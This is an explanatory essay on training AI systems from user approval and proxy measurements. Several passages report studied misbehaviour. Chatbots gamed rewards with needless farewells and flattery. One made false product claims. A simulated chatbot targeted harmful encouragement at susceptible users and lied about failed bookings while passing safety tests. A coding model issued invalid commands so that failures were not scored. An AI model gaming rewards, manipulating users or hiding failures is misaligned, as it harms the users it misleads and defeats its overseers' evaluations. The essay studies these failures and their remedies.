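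Next they trained a *reward model*, a reward function learned from data, to predict the probability p that a response would get a heart. It learned from a million examples, each with up to ten earlier turns of the conversation and a label y, which was 1 for a heart and 0 for none. Because hearts are so rare, the researchers raised their share of the examples to 10%. Training minimised the standard penalty for a wrong probability:

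−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The finished model scored a response with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones and sometimes marked down justified refusals.

The researchers then trained the chatbot on three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and love. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four responses, a reward model picked the best, and training made responses like it more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the original chatbot. The weights on helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on love varied. The researchers then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

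| Weight on love | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 responses. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to nearly 19%. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The version with the 28% gain scored 16% lower on helpfulness, although Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the training maintained helpfulness and safety.

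That version also gamed the reward. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get one as the average message. The chatbot began to end conversations for no reason and answered gibberish with repeated farewells. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

If farewells kept their twofold advantage, though, the extra ones would explain only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the gain probably came from the chatbot's more cheerful tone, which is harder to count than the word "bye". Han and colleagues suggest rewarding love only when a response also scores well on helpfulness. This should stop needless farewells, but it would still reward responses that are both helpful and flattering.

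### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers call excessive agreement and flattery *sycophancy*. In response, the company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

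OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to a model trained on several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no measurements separating the causes, so the episode does not show that the ratings alone caused the sycophancy.

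User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. A small group of users tried it in a live test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". A live test based on user ratings is a weak check on a model trained on user ratings, because both miss whatever users overlook. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when live tests look good.

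*Position* (2026), a paper on optimising language models for well-being, argues that such failures are predictable. When ratings reward affirmation, a model learns to treat comforting someone and agreeing with them as the same thing. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. Whether that would work depends on why approval is a flawed training signal.

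### Approval given before the consequences

Sometimes people approve of advice because they don't yet know how it will turn out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop in which a chatbot can see every product's features but the customer can't. The customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. The customer's true benefit is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that doesn't meet the requirement. For a suitable purchase, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

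Language models played the customers and rated the chatbot at the end of each conversation. As the chatbot trained on these ratings, the customers' satisfaction rose but their true benefit fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot learned to claim that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Another chatbot trained on ratings given after a simulation showed the customer what the purchase was like. In one example, that chatbot said that none of the televisions met the requirement.

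Chatbots trained in these two ways were also tested on 200 people. Right after the conversation, ratings were almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. Once buyers learned whether their item met the requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. Of the buyers who used the first chatbot, 64% chose to return their purchase, compared with 23% for the second.

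Delaying the rating works because a customer who rates early is rating a prediction of the outcome, which the chatbot can inflate. If a separate simulation supplies the outcome without seeing the chatbot's claims, exaggerating them does not raise the rating. This is true even when the simulation is inaccurate, although it will then sometimes reward bad advice. A television's resolution is easy to look up, but to rate a fitness plan this way, the simulation would have to predict the effects of six months of training.

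Real ratings show a similar pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) analysed over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations that might give people false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. All three kinds got more thumbs-up than average. But ratings were well below average when the transcript showed that someone had actually acted or judged in a way that wasn't their own. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

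However, ratings stayed above average when the transcript showed that a user had adopted a false belief, presumably because the user still believed it. Asking people later would therefore catch many regretted messages but miss any falsehood they had not yet discovered. The data are limited because only some users leave ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer.

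Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model, of the kind used to train Claude, on 360 prompts written to invite harmful answers. Choosing the response it scored highest from up to 32 did not change the rate of harmful answers much. So the reward model did not reproduce users' apparent preference for these answers, but it did not correct for it either.

### Approval that the system influences

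A chatbot can also raise its ratings by manipulating the person who gives them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would teach a chatbot to do this. They prepared 128,000 opening situations of four kinds. Some users wanted encouragement in a harmful habit, some were wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time, and some asked political questions. The rest wanted to book something, but the booking tool failed and they could not see the failure.

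Language models played the users and gave the chatbot's responses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The chatbot began as a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3, and each round of further training made the responses with a thumbs-up more likely. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use, leaving out the drawbacks of harmful choices, agreeing with extreme political views, and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

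In that experiment, every simulated user was susceptible to such behaviour. The researchers then reran the conversations about harmful habits with a group in which only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged only them, giving everyone else appropriate advice. It showed no difference from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

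Two remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, this stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead.

The experiment included simulated users written to reward harm, so it shows that training can find such people if they exist, but not how many there are. The thumbs data from Claude suggest that real users sometimes approve of answers that may harm them, but they don't show that any deployed chatbot learned to seek those users out. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes, as a hypothesis still to be tested, a loop in which agreeable replies bring people back, they confide more,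 and the system exploits what they confide.

Delayed reports would catch some of this influence. A traveller with a non-existent booking finds out at the airport at the latest, so a rating given after the trip would penalize the lie. But a traveller whom the chatbot talked out of the trip has no outcome to report. The shopping study has the same gap, because people who didn't buy anything learned nothing new before their second rating.

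Cursor had a version of this problem with real users. It had been discarding examples in which its model, Composer, issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The company now counts invalid commands as failures and has changed how the reward treats edits. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is less likely to succeed in live use, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a benchmark. This is plausible for code that doesn't run, but less so for flattery, since users may enjoy it.

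### Approval from users who differ

An average approval rate also hides disagreement. Suppose 70 of a fitness app's 100 users like a strict coach, the other 30 like a gentle one, and each gives a thumbs-up only to the style they like. If the app has to pick one style, it gets the most approval by being strict with everyone, and 30 people get a coach they dislike. OpenAI made a similar point about ChatGPT, which had a single default personality and 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update.

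People who react more often also have more influence on training. Hearts on Meta AI were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so someone who only asks for facts has little effect on how a chatbot trained on hearts behaves.

The fitness app could please all 100 users by learning which style each one prefers. But the same ability let the chatbot in the 2024 experiment pick out the 2% who rewarded encouragement. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to single out this way, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it.

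Reports of outcomes would settle disagreements about what works, but not about what is worth putting up with. If the 70 users like strict coaching only because they expect it to make them fitter, six months of measurements could change their minds. But two users may end the six months with the same resting heart rate, one glad to have had the strict coach and the other wishing they had never installed the app.

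## Testing whether a measurement predicts the outcome people care about

A fitness app has to act months before anyone can tell whether it makes people fitter. Doctors have the same problem with patient survival, and companies have it with customer retention over the next year. In these cases, researchers use a faster measurement, called a *surrogate outcome* or surrogate, in place of the slow outcome. In cancer trials, tumour size is a common surrogate for survival.

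A surrogate is a proxy that comes with a statistical claim that an action's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Researchers can test this claim, and it sometimes turns out to be badly wrong. Most designers of hand-written rewards have not run such a test.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra, badly timed heartbeats, and those who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed likely that the drugs would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this in 1987. It randomly assigned patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress to either a drug or a placebo.

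In 1989 an interim analysis found more deaths among patients taking two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, and the investigators stopped using both. In the final count, reported in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of 10 months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Heart rhythm problems killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, while other heart problems killed 17 and 5, respectively. A follow-up trial of another drug also ended early because of excess deaths, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

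The drugs suppressed the extra beats, so a learning system rewarded for reducing those beats would have prescribed the drugs and received more reward even as its patients died.

### Correlation and effect

The number of extra heartbeats predicted death, but this did not mean lowering it would save anyone. Heart damage may cause the extra beats and also make the heart more likely to stop, in which case a drug that removes the beats does not repair the damage. A drug may also do harm that the beat count doesn't measure. The final analysis did not establish how these drugs killed people.

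Resting heart rate has the same weakness when used to measure fitness. Fit people tend to have a low one, but beta blockers, a common type of heart medicine, also lower it without any exercise. An app that rewards a falling resting heart rate relies on its users to lower it by getting fitter.

Statisticians use the term *surrogate paradox* for cases where an action improves the surrogate, the surrogate is associated with better outcomes, and the action still makes the outcome worse. This can happen even if improving the surrogate does improve the outcome. Suppose walking two thousand extra steps a day adds a minute to the time a user can last on a treadmill after six months. If the app gets those steps by waking the user an hour early, and the lost sleep takes two minutes off, the user ends up lasting a minute less.

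### Prentice's criteria

Under the strict definition that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), a measurement counts as a surrogate only if a test for whether a treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test for whether it affects the true outcome. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) lists tests that statisticians use in practice: whether the treatment affects the outcome, whether it affects the surrogate, and whether the surrogate is related to the outcome. The beat count would have passed the last two.

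The most demanding criterion is that the surrogate must account for the treatment's whole effect. If W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, then

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

A surrogate passes this test if, once you know its value for a patient, knowing which treatment they received doesn't improve your prediction of their outcome. The count of extra heartbeats failed the test for the heart drugs. Patients on the drugs had fewer extra beats but more deaths, so the drugs must have affected survival in some way that the count didn't capture.

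To check the criterion directly, a researcher needs data on the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome for the same people. Once the outcome has been measured, the surrogate can only save time on the next treatment, which may work differently.

### The surrogate index

A single measurement rarely captures all of an action's effects. A smaller school class may raise a pupil's later earnings through mathematics, reading and social skills, but a mathematics test measures only the first. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) therefore combine several short-term measurements into one prediction of the long-term outcome in *The Surrogate Index*.

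They use two datasets. The first is an experiment that records the treatment and the short-term measurements but ends before the outcome arrives. The second contains the measurements and the outcome for other people, with no record of the treatment. The surrogate index is the average outcome in the second dataset among people with short-term measurements s and background characteristics x:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, second dataset]

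The researcher then calculates μ for everyone in the experiment. If the experiment assigned the treatment at random,

estimated long-term effect = average μ with the treatment − average μ without it

Suppose old fitness records show that each extra thousand daily steps in the first month is associated with 0.5 more minutes on the treadmill at six months, and each drop of one beat per minute in resting heart rate with 0.4 more. A new version of the app adds two thousand daily steps and lowers resting heart rate by one beat per minute. The index predicts a gain of 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 minutes, without anyone waiting six months.

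The weights in the reward depend on how well each measurement predicts the outcome, rather than on the designer's opinion. Someone still has to decide that treadmill time is the outcome worth predicting.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness.* Apart from the recorded characteristics, nothing that affects the results also influenced who got the treatment. Random assignment takes care of this.
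- *Surrogacy.* The measurements together meet Prentice's demanding criterion.
- *Comparability.* People with the same measurements and characteristics have the same spread of outcomes in both datasets.

Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions cannot be tested when the data come in two separate pieces like this. A researcher can only argue for them or wait to observe the outcome.

Surrogacy can fail even if the treatment works entirely through the measurements. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) traces this to hidden causes shared by the measurement and the outcome. For example, people with a lot of free time may walk more and go to the gym more. Some of the 0.5 minutes per thousand steps is then due to the gym, so an app that adds steps without adding free time will improve the outcome less than the index predicts.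 *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tries to correct for such causes.

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme in California that had already tracked people for nine years. They hid the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them with data from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. An index built from six quarters of employment, earnings and benefit records came close to the real nine-year effects. For employment, the standard errors were 35% smaller than those from the long-term data, because the index leaves out chance events unrelated to the training. They propose building a library of indices that have passed such tests, each for one type of programme.

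For reward design, training a policy on an index provides more direct evidence. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for choosing which customers to target. A rule trained on predicted 18-month revenue did better than existing practice, while one trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on it. A rule trained on actual 18-month revenue performed similarly to the one trained on predictions, but there was too little data to rule out a sizeable difference between them.

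### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Large online platforms have records of thousands of earlier experiments, which a doctor or a school seldom has. In each experiment, called an *A/B test*, the platform shows a changed version of the product to randomly chosen users and compares them with everyone else. The tests usually last days or weeks, but the company cares about a slower *north star metric*, such as how many people still use the product every day six months later.

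*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) combines the knowledge of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. They also found it hard to do better than the simplest surrogate, the early value of the north star metric itself.

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reviewed 200 Netflix A/B tests. They found that a prediction from the first 14 days led to the same statistical conclusion as the real result at day 63 about 95% of the time. But that rate could be high because most changes had no clear effect at either date. The 14-day prediction identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that were clear successes at day 63.

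An early metric can miss an effect because it is noisy or because it measures the wrong thing. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, put both problems into one formula. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect in a new test and the true long-term effect:

quality = ρ / √(1 + noise / spread)

Here ρ is the correlation between true effects on the proxy and true effects on the north star. The noise is the variance that chance adds to the proxy in the new test, and the spread is how much true effects on the proxy vary from test to test. Doubling the number of users halves the noise, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test. Two invented proxies show how:

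| Proxy | ρ | Quality with 1 million users | Quality with 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return visits (noise / spread = 8 at 1 million) | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Clicks (noise / spread = 0.56 at 1 million) | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Clicks are the better guide in the small test, but return visits are better in the large one. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) extends this idea by weighting the proxy and the north star metric according to the size of the test.

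Estimating ρ from old tests is hard because chance differences between groups can affect both metrics. If one group happens to contain keener users, its clicks and later visits will both be high, even if the change did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues note that analysts who shuffle users into fake experiments, with no treatment, still find strong relationships between metrics. Tripuraneni and colleagues fit a statistical model that separates this shared noise from the true effects. On 307 tests of a recommendation system, their weighted combination of three metrics had a quality of 0.30, against 0.28 for an earlier way of combining them and 0.26 for the best single metric. A correlation of 0.30 is still a weak guide to any one decision.

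In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023) measure a metric's *sensitivity*, the share of past tests in which it moved detectably, and its *directionality*, its correlation with the long-term north star metric. Across 70 metrics, the more sensitive ones tended to correlate less with the north star. The method searches over weighted combinations of metrics and keeps those that are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other combination is better on one property without being worse on the other. A person then picks one of these combinations.

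The researchers fitted a proxy to 300 tests and evaluated it on over 500 later ones. The proxy showed a detectable change 8.5 times as often as the early north star metric. When the long-term north star showed a clear effect, the proxy detected it 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the early north star, and never showed a clear effect in the opposite direction. In other analyses, the proxy showed a clear opposite effect in fewer than 1% of tests.

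However, "long-term" here meant the last week of a 30-day test. Facebook once kept a random group of users on a version of its feed with weaker penalties for clickbait and other low-quality content. These users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. Sigerson and colleagues list changes to content quality among the few areas where such reversals are common. A system trained on a month of activity would learn to show people more clickbait, and a 30-day test would wrongly support that choice.

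### A reward for brushing teeth

Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, builds near-term measurements into its reward. Twice a day, an hour before the user normally brushes, a reinforcement learner decides whether to send an encouraging message. Tooth decay develops too slowly to guide those decisions, so the app measures brushing through sensors in the user's electric toothbrush.

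Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define the quality of a brushing session as

Q = min(B − P, 180)

where B is the number of seconds spent brushing and P the number spent pressing too hard. The cap stops the app from encouraging people to brush for ever. The team also wanted to reward brushing all parts of the mouth evenly, but the toothbrush recorded this in only about 82% of sessions, since it needed a Bluetooth connection and a user standing near the dock. They left it out, so three minutes spent only on the front teeth can earn the maximum score of 180.

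The app learns from the reward Q − C, where Q is seconds of good brushing and C is a penalty for sending a message to someone who has already had many. C increases by 100 if the user has been brushing well and got messages more than about half the time in the past week, and by another 100 if they got messages more than about 80% of the time, however well they brush. To offset a penalty of 100, a message has to add at least 100 seconds of good brushing, which mostly means getting someone to brush who would have skipped it.

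The penalty compensates for the learner optimizing only the immediate reward, which doesn't account for users later ignoring its messages. In simulations of 72 users over 70 days, users brushed worst without the penalty in every setting. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the designers had no data on how people respond to messages and programmed the simulated users to lose interest at exactly the thresholds that trigger the penalty. The simulations therefore show that the penalty helps if users behave as the designers expect.

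*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the app's subsequent clinical trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants. The learner pooled everyone's data and updated once a week. Brushing scores are a comparatively safe surrogate here because dentists have good reason to think that brushing prevents decay, and an app that can only send a message or send nothing has few ways to raise the scores without increasing brushing.

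### Language models that propose rewards at YouTube

In Oralytics, people chose the measurements and the form of the reward. YouTube uses language models for much of that work. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that rewrite parts of the video recommender, including its reward, and test the changes on live users.

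This is also a two-level optimisation. On the inner level, a ranking model trains on the current reward. On the outer level, the agents search for the reward and other settings that produce the ranking model with the best results on YouTube's north star metrics. The outer level is therefore guided by business metrics, whereas Silver and Sutton's would be guided by user feedback. A language model reads the history of earlier attempts and proposes a change to the code, which takes the place of calculating a gradient.

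One agent searches the logs for signals that might matter. It may find that people watch shared videos for longer. It writes a new reward that uses the signal, trains a ranking model on that reward, and scores the model with a quick proxy, such as how well its rankings predict long watches. The agent can't simply compare training errors, because a reward that counts only clicks would have a lower error than a richer one just by being easier to predict. A second agent picks the most promising candidates each day and runs A/B tests on them, within limits on how far certain other metrics may move. People supply the initial research idea and review the final results.

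The agents multiplied the old reward, which had the form (A + B) × C, by a new factor that reflects whether the user is actively engaging with the site. In the live test, this raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% (95% confidence interval 0.02% to 0.08%) and a metric for that part of the site by 0.17%. Within two weeks, the agents also retuned four numbers in the reward, raising the two metrics by another 0.05% and 0.21%. Engineers had tried for months before that without improving both metrics. Across all the agents' launches, including changes to the model itself, the average gain on the YouTube-wide metric was larger than the gains from 64% of manual launches in the previous six months.

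The live A/B test is important because it measures what the new reward does to users. People watch shared videos for longer, but this is a correlation, and a reward built on it could easily fail. Wang and colleagues present the goal as long-term user satisfaction, but they report unnamed business metrics, with feedback that takes days or weeks. That may be too short, since Facebook's weaker clickbait penalties would have looked good for at least a month. Running around a hundred experiments a week also makes it more likely that some will pass by chance.

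### Strategies that no past experiment tried

All of these methods learn from past actions, but an optimising agent looks for whatever scores highest on the surrogate, including actions that don't appear in the old data. One participant in the platform workshop gave an example in which past experiments show that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so a team starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 well.

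Athey and colleagues describe the same failure with advertisements. When ads are informative, people who click on them often go on to buy. If the next ad is clickbait, people click on it without being interested in the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would help, since clickbait doesn't keep people there. But an agent rewarded for both clicks and time on the site would have a reason to find ways to keep people there.

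The historical record also has the least data on the most harmful changes an agent could make. Companies stop a test early if it is going badly, so they know little about how their surrogates behave under harmful changes. The workshop participants mostly agreed that a surrogate works well only for the type of experiment it came from, and that one learned from notification experiments could be very misleading for ranking experiments. A fitness agent that falsifies heart-rate readings differs even more from anything in the records.

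The remedy is to run a long experiment on the agent's own behaviour and refit the surrogate to the results. Zito and colleagues refit theirs every five or six months and keep some users on the old version of the product as a check. After each refit, though, the agent optimises the new surrogate and may find a new way to raise it without improving the outcome, and correcting that means waiting for the outcome again. A company with a 30-day outcome can repeat this several times a year, but the developers of an app meant to prevent heart disease might wait decades for their first results.

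## Learning the weights from comparisons and demonstrations

A surrogate index takes its weights from old outcome records, and a new fitness app has no such records. It can still learn the weights from its user, by asking which of two outcomes they prefer or by watching what they do. In both cases, a program infers a reward that would explain the person's behaviour.

### From choices to weights

Suppose the app's reward gives 0.5 for each extra hour of sleep and 0.1 for each extra thousand steps. An extra hour of sleep then earns 0.5 and three thousand extra steps earn 0.3. The reward favours the sleep, but a real person facing such a close choice would not give the same answer every time. Most methods allow for this with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

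P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Here the difference is 0.2, so the model predicts that the user will choose the sleep about 55% of the time. A difference of 2 would give 88%. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

To fit the weights, a program minimises a penalty for each answer:

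loss = −log P(the option the person chose)

If the user chooses the sleep, the loss is 0.60. If they choose the walk, which the current weights make less likely, it is 0.80. After each answer, the program can adjust the weights by

step size × (1 − P(chosen option)) × (features of the chosen option − features of the rejected one)

Suppose the user chooses the walk, which had a predicted probability of 0.45 and comes with one hour less sleep and three thousand more steps than the alternative. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on sleep falls from 0.5 to about 0.445 and the weight on steps rises from 0.1 to about 0.265. The walk's predicted probability is now 0.59. In practice, a program fits hundreds or thousands of answers together, so no single answer has this much effect.

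The ratio of the original weights is an exchange rate, with an hour of sleep worth five thousand steps. Their overall size reflects how consistently the user answers, not how much they care about getting fit. Doubling both weights leaves every ranking the same but raises the 55% to 60%.

If the user has not yet lived through the two days they are comparing, their answer is a prejudgement in Silver and Sutton's sense.

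### Comparisons of video clips

Christiano and colleagues got learning a reward from comparisons to work with large neural networks in 2017. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long. They chose the better clip, called a tie, or said they couldn't compare the two. The system discarded the pairs they couldn't compare. A neural network learned to assign a reward to each moment so that the total for each clip predicted the contractors' choices. At the same time, the system trained a policy on that reward and drew new clips from the policy's behaviour.

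The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. In the plain Bradley-Terry model, a wrong answer to an obvious question has almost no probability, so a single accidental answer could change the learned reward a lot. They also trained three reward networks on different samples of the answers and asked people to compare the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. On some tasks, this method worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

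With 700 comparisons, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, although it never saw the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The researchers also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward formula, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

When people made all their comparisons at the start of training, the system sometimes failed in strange ways. One agent playing *Pong* learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward network had been trained only on clips of early play, so it predicted rewards in later play incorrectly. People therefore have to keep comparing clips as the agent changes, just as companies have to refit their surrogates.

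### Inferring a reward from what people do

Sometimes it is easier to show what you want than to answer questions about it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to extract a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning* because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward to behaviour.

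If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a learner that matches the expert's average total for each feature earns the same average reward as the expert under any weights, so it does not need to know them. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used this to train policies that perform nearly as well as the expert, even if the learner never recovers the expert's reward.

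Many rewards fit the same behaviour, however, including one that gives zero for everything. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose among the explanations by matching the feature totals and otherwise keeping the predicted behaviour as random as possible. This leads to the formula

P(path) = e^R(path) / Z

where a path is a whole course of action and Z is the sum of e^R over every path the person could have taken. With only two paths, it is the Bradley-Terry formula.

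Suppose that each day a user sleeps an extra hour, walks three thousand extra steps or does neither. With weights of 0.5 and 0.1, the rewards are 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and the predicted shares of days are 41%, 34% and 25%. A ten-day diary has six walks, three lie-ins and one day of neither. The program improves the weights by moving them in the direction

average features in the diary − average features that the current weights predict

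The diary averages 0.3 extra hours of sleep and 1.8 thousand extra steps a day, while the weights predict 0.41 and 1.01. The program therefore starts by raising the weight on steps and lowering the weight on sleep. It keeps adjusting them until the averages match, at about 1.10 per hour of sleep and 0.60 per thousand steps. Those weights predict the diary's shares exactly.

Real problems have far too many paths to list. Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose road network had over 300,000 segments. They calculated the sums efficiently and considered only reasonably good routes. Each route had 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On trips that the program had not trained on, its most likely route matched 79% of the driver's actual route by distance, compared with 72% for the fastest route.

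Taxi drivers are good at driving, but the diary of someone who wants to get fitter records the habits they hope to change. If they spent nine evenings out of ten on the sofa, the program will assign a high reward to sitting on the sofa. The formula allows for random lapses but not for someone who regularly acts against their own goal. Training the app on a fitter person's diary instead would teach it that person's priorities.

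### Asking about what a demonstration left out

Even skilled people can't attend to everything at once. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person guiding a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. The person keeps the cup upright every time but moves it past a laptop at varying distances. Standard methods treat the laptop as irrelevant, although the person may have been busy with the cup.

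The method measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which the demonstrator either did or did not control that feature. A language model helps rule out features irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that take that feature into account.

Five months later, the same researchers replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026). The robot keeps the weights it learned for well-demonstrated features, discards what it inferred about neglected ones, and assumes irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then asks about the pair of movements whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. After five questions in simulation, its choices earned 13% more reward than those of a standard method that relied on the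 demonstrations throughout.

In a study with 12 people, discarding the misleading weights and telling participants which feature to watch both improved the learned reward. But a person who looks only at the distance to a bystander gives no information about how to trade it off against the distance to the laptop. One participant was not "sure how much to prioritize" the feature over the others. When the simulated demonstrations had neglected one feature, the version that specified which feature to watch improved over the first few questions and then got worse.

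### EARS

In both of those studies, the researchers gave the robot its list of candidate features. Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), the procedure that Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill applied to pandemic lockdowns, uses language models to write the list. EARS also learns a reward before any agent has acted. Christiano's system needs an agent to act while people watch, which is fine for a simulated robot but dangerous when the agent gives insulin.

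The method starts with a conversation between two copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They receive a description of the task and of everything the system can observe. Following a fixed series of prompts, they propose objectives, drop any they can't measure from the observations, and write a short program to calculate a feature for each one that remains. They also estimate the lowest and highest total each feature could reach over a whole run.

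EARS then generates imagined outcomes without a simulator. Each outcome is a list of feature totals, each drawn at random from its estimated range. For the fitness app, an outcome might be a week with 52 hours of sleep and 60,000 steps. The two outcomes in a pair differ in at most two features, because the researchers expected such pairs to be easier to judge.

EARS chooses each question using ten small neural networks fitted to the answers so far. Each network predicts the preference for every candidate pair, and EARS selects the pair on which the predictions vary most, since a pair on which they agree would add little information. It updates the networks after each answer. At the end, it fits one weight per feature with the Bradley-Terry loss.

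A second version assumes the answers contain no mistakes. Each answer then rules out every set of weights that would rank the pair the other way, and EARS queries only pairs that the remaining sets rank differently.

The researchers tested EARS on setting lockdown rules, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling a fleet of self-driving cars on a highway. Each task had two reference rewards from earlier research. They scored a learned reward by its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is 1 if the learned reward ranks runs in the same order as the reference reward and −1 if it reverses the order.

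In the first tests, 2,000 answers came from the reference reward, with some random errors. EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the two pandemic rewards and 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin rewards. Skipping the conversation and using the raw observations as features lowered the second pandemic score from 0.94 to about zero and the insulin scores to 0.44 and 0.07. The pandemic simulator has 312 observed quantities, many of them irrelevant, and the procedure wasted questions on the irrelevant ones.

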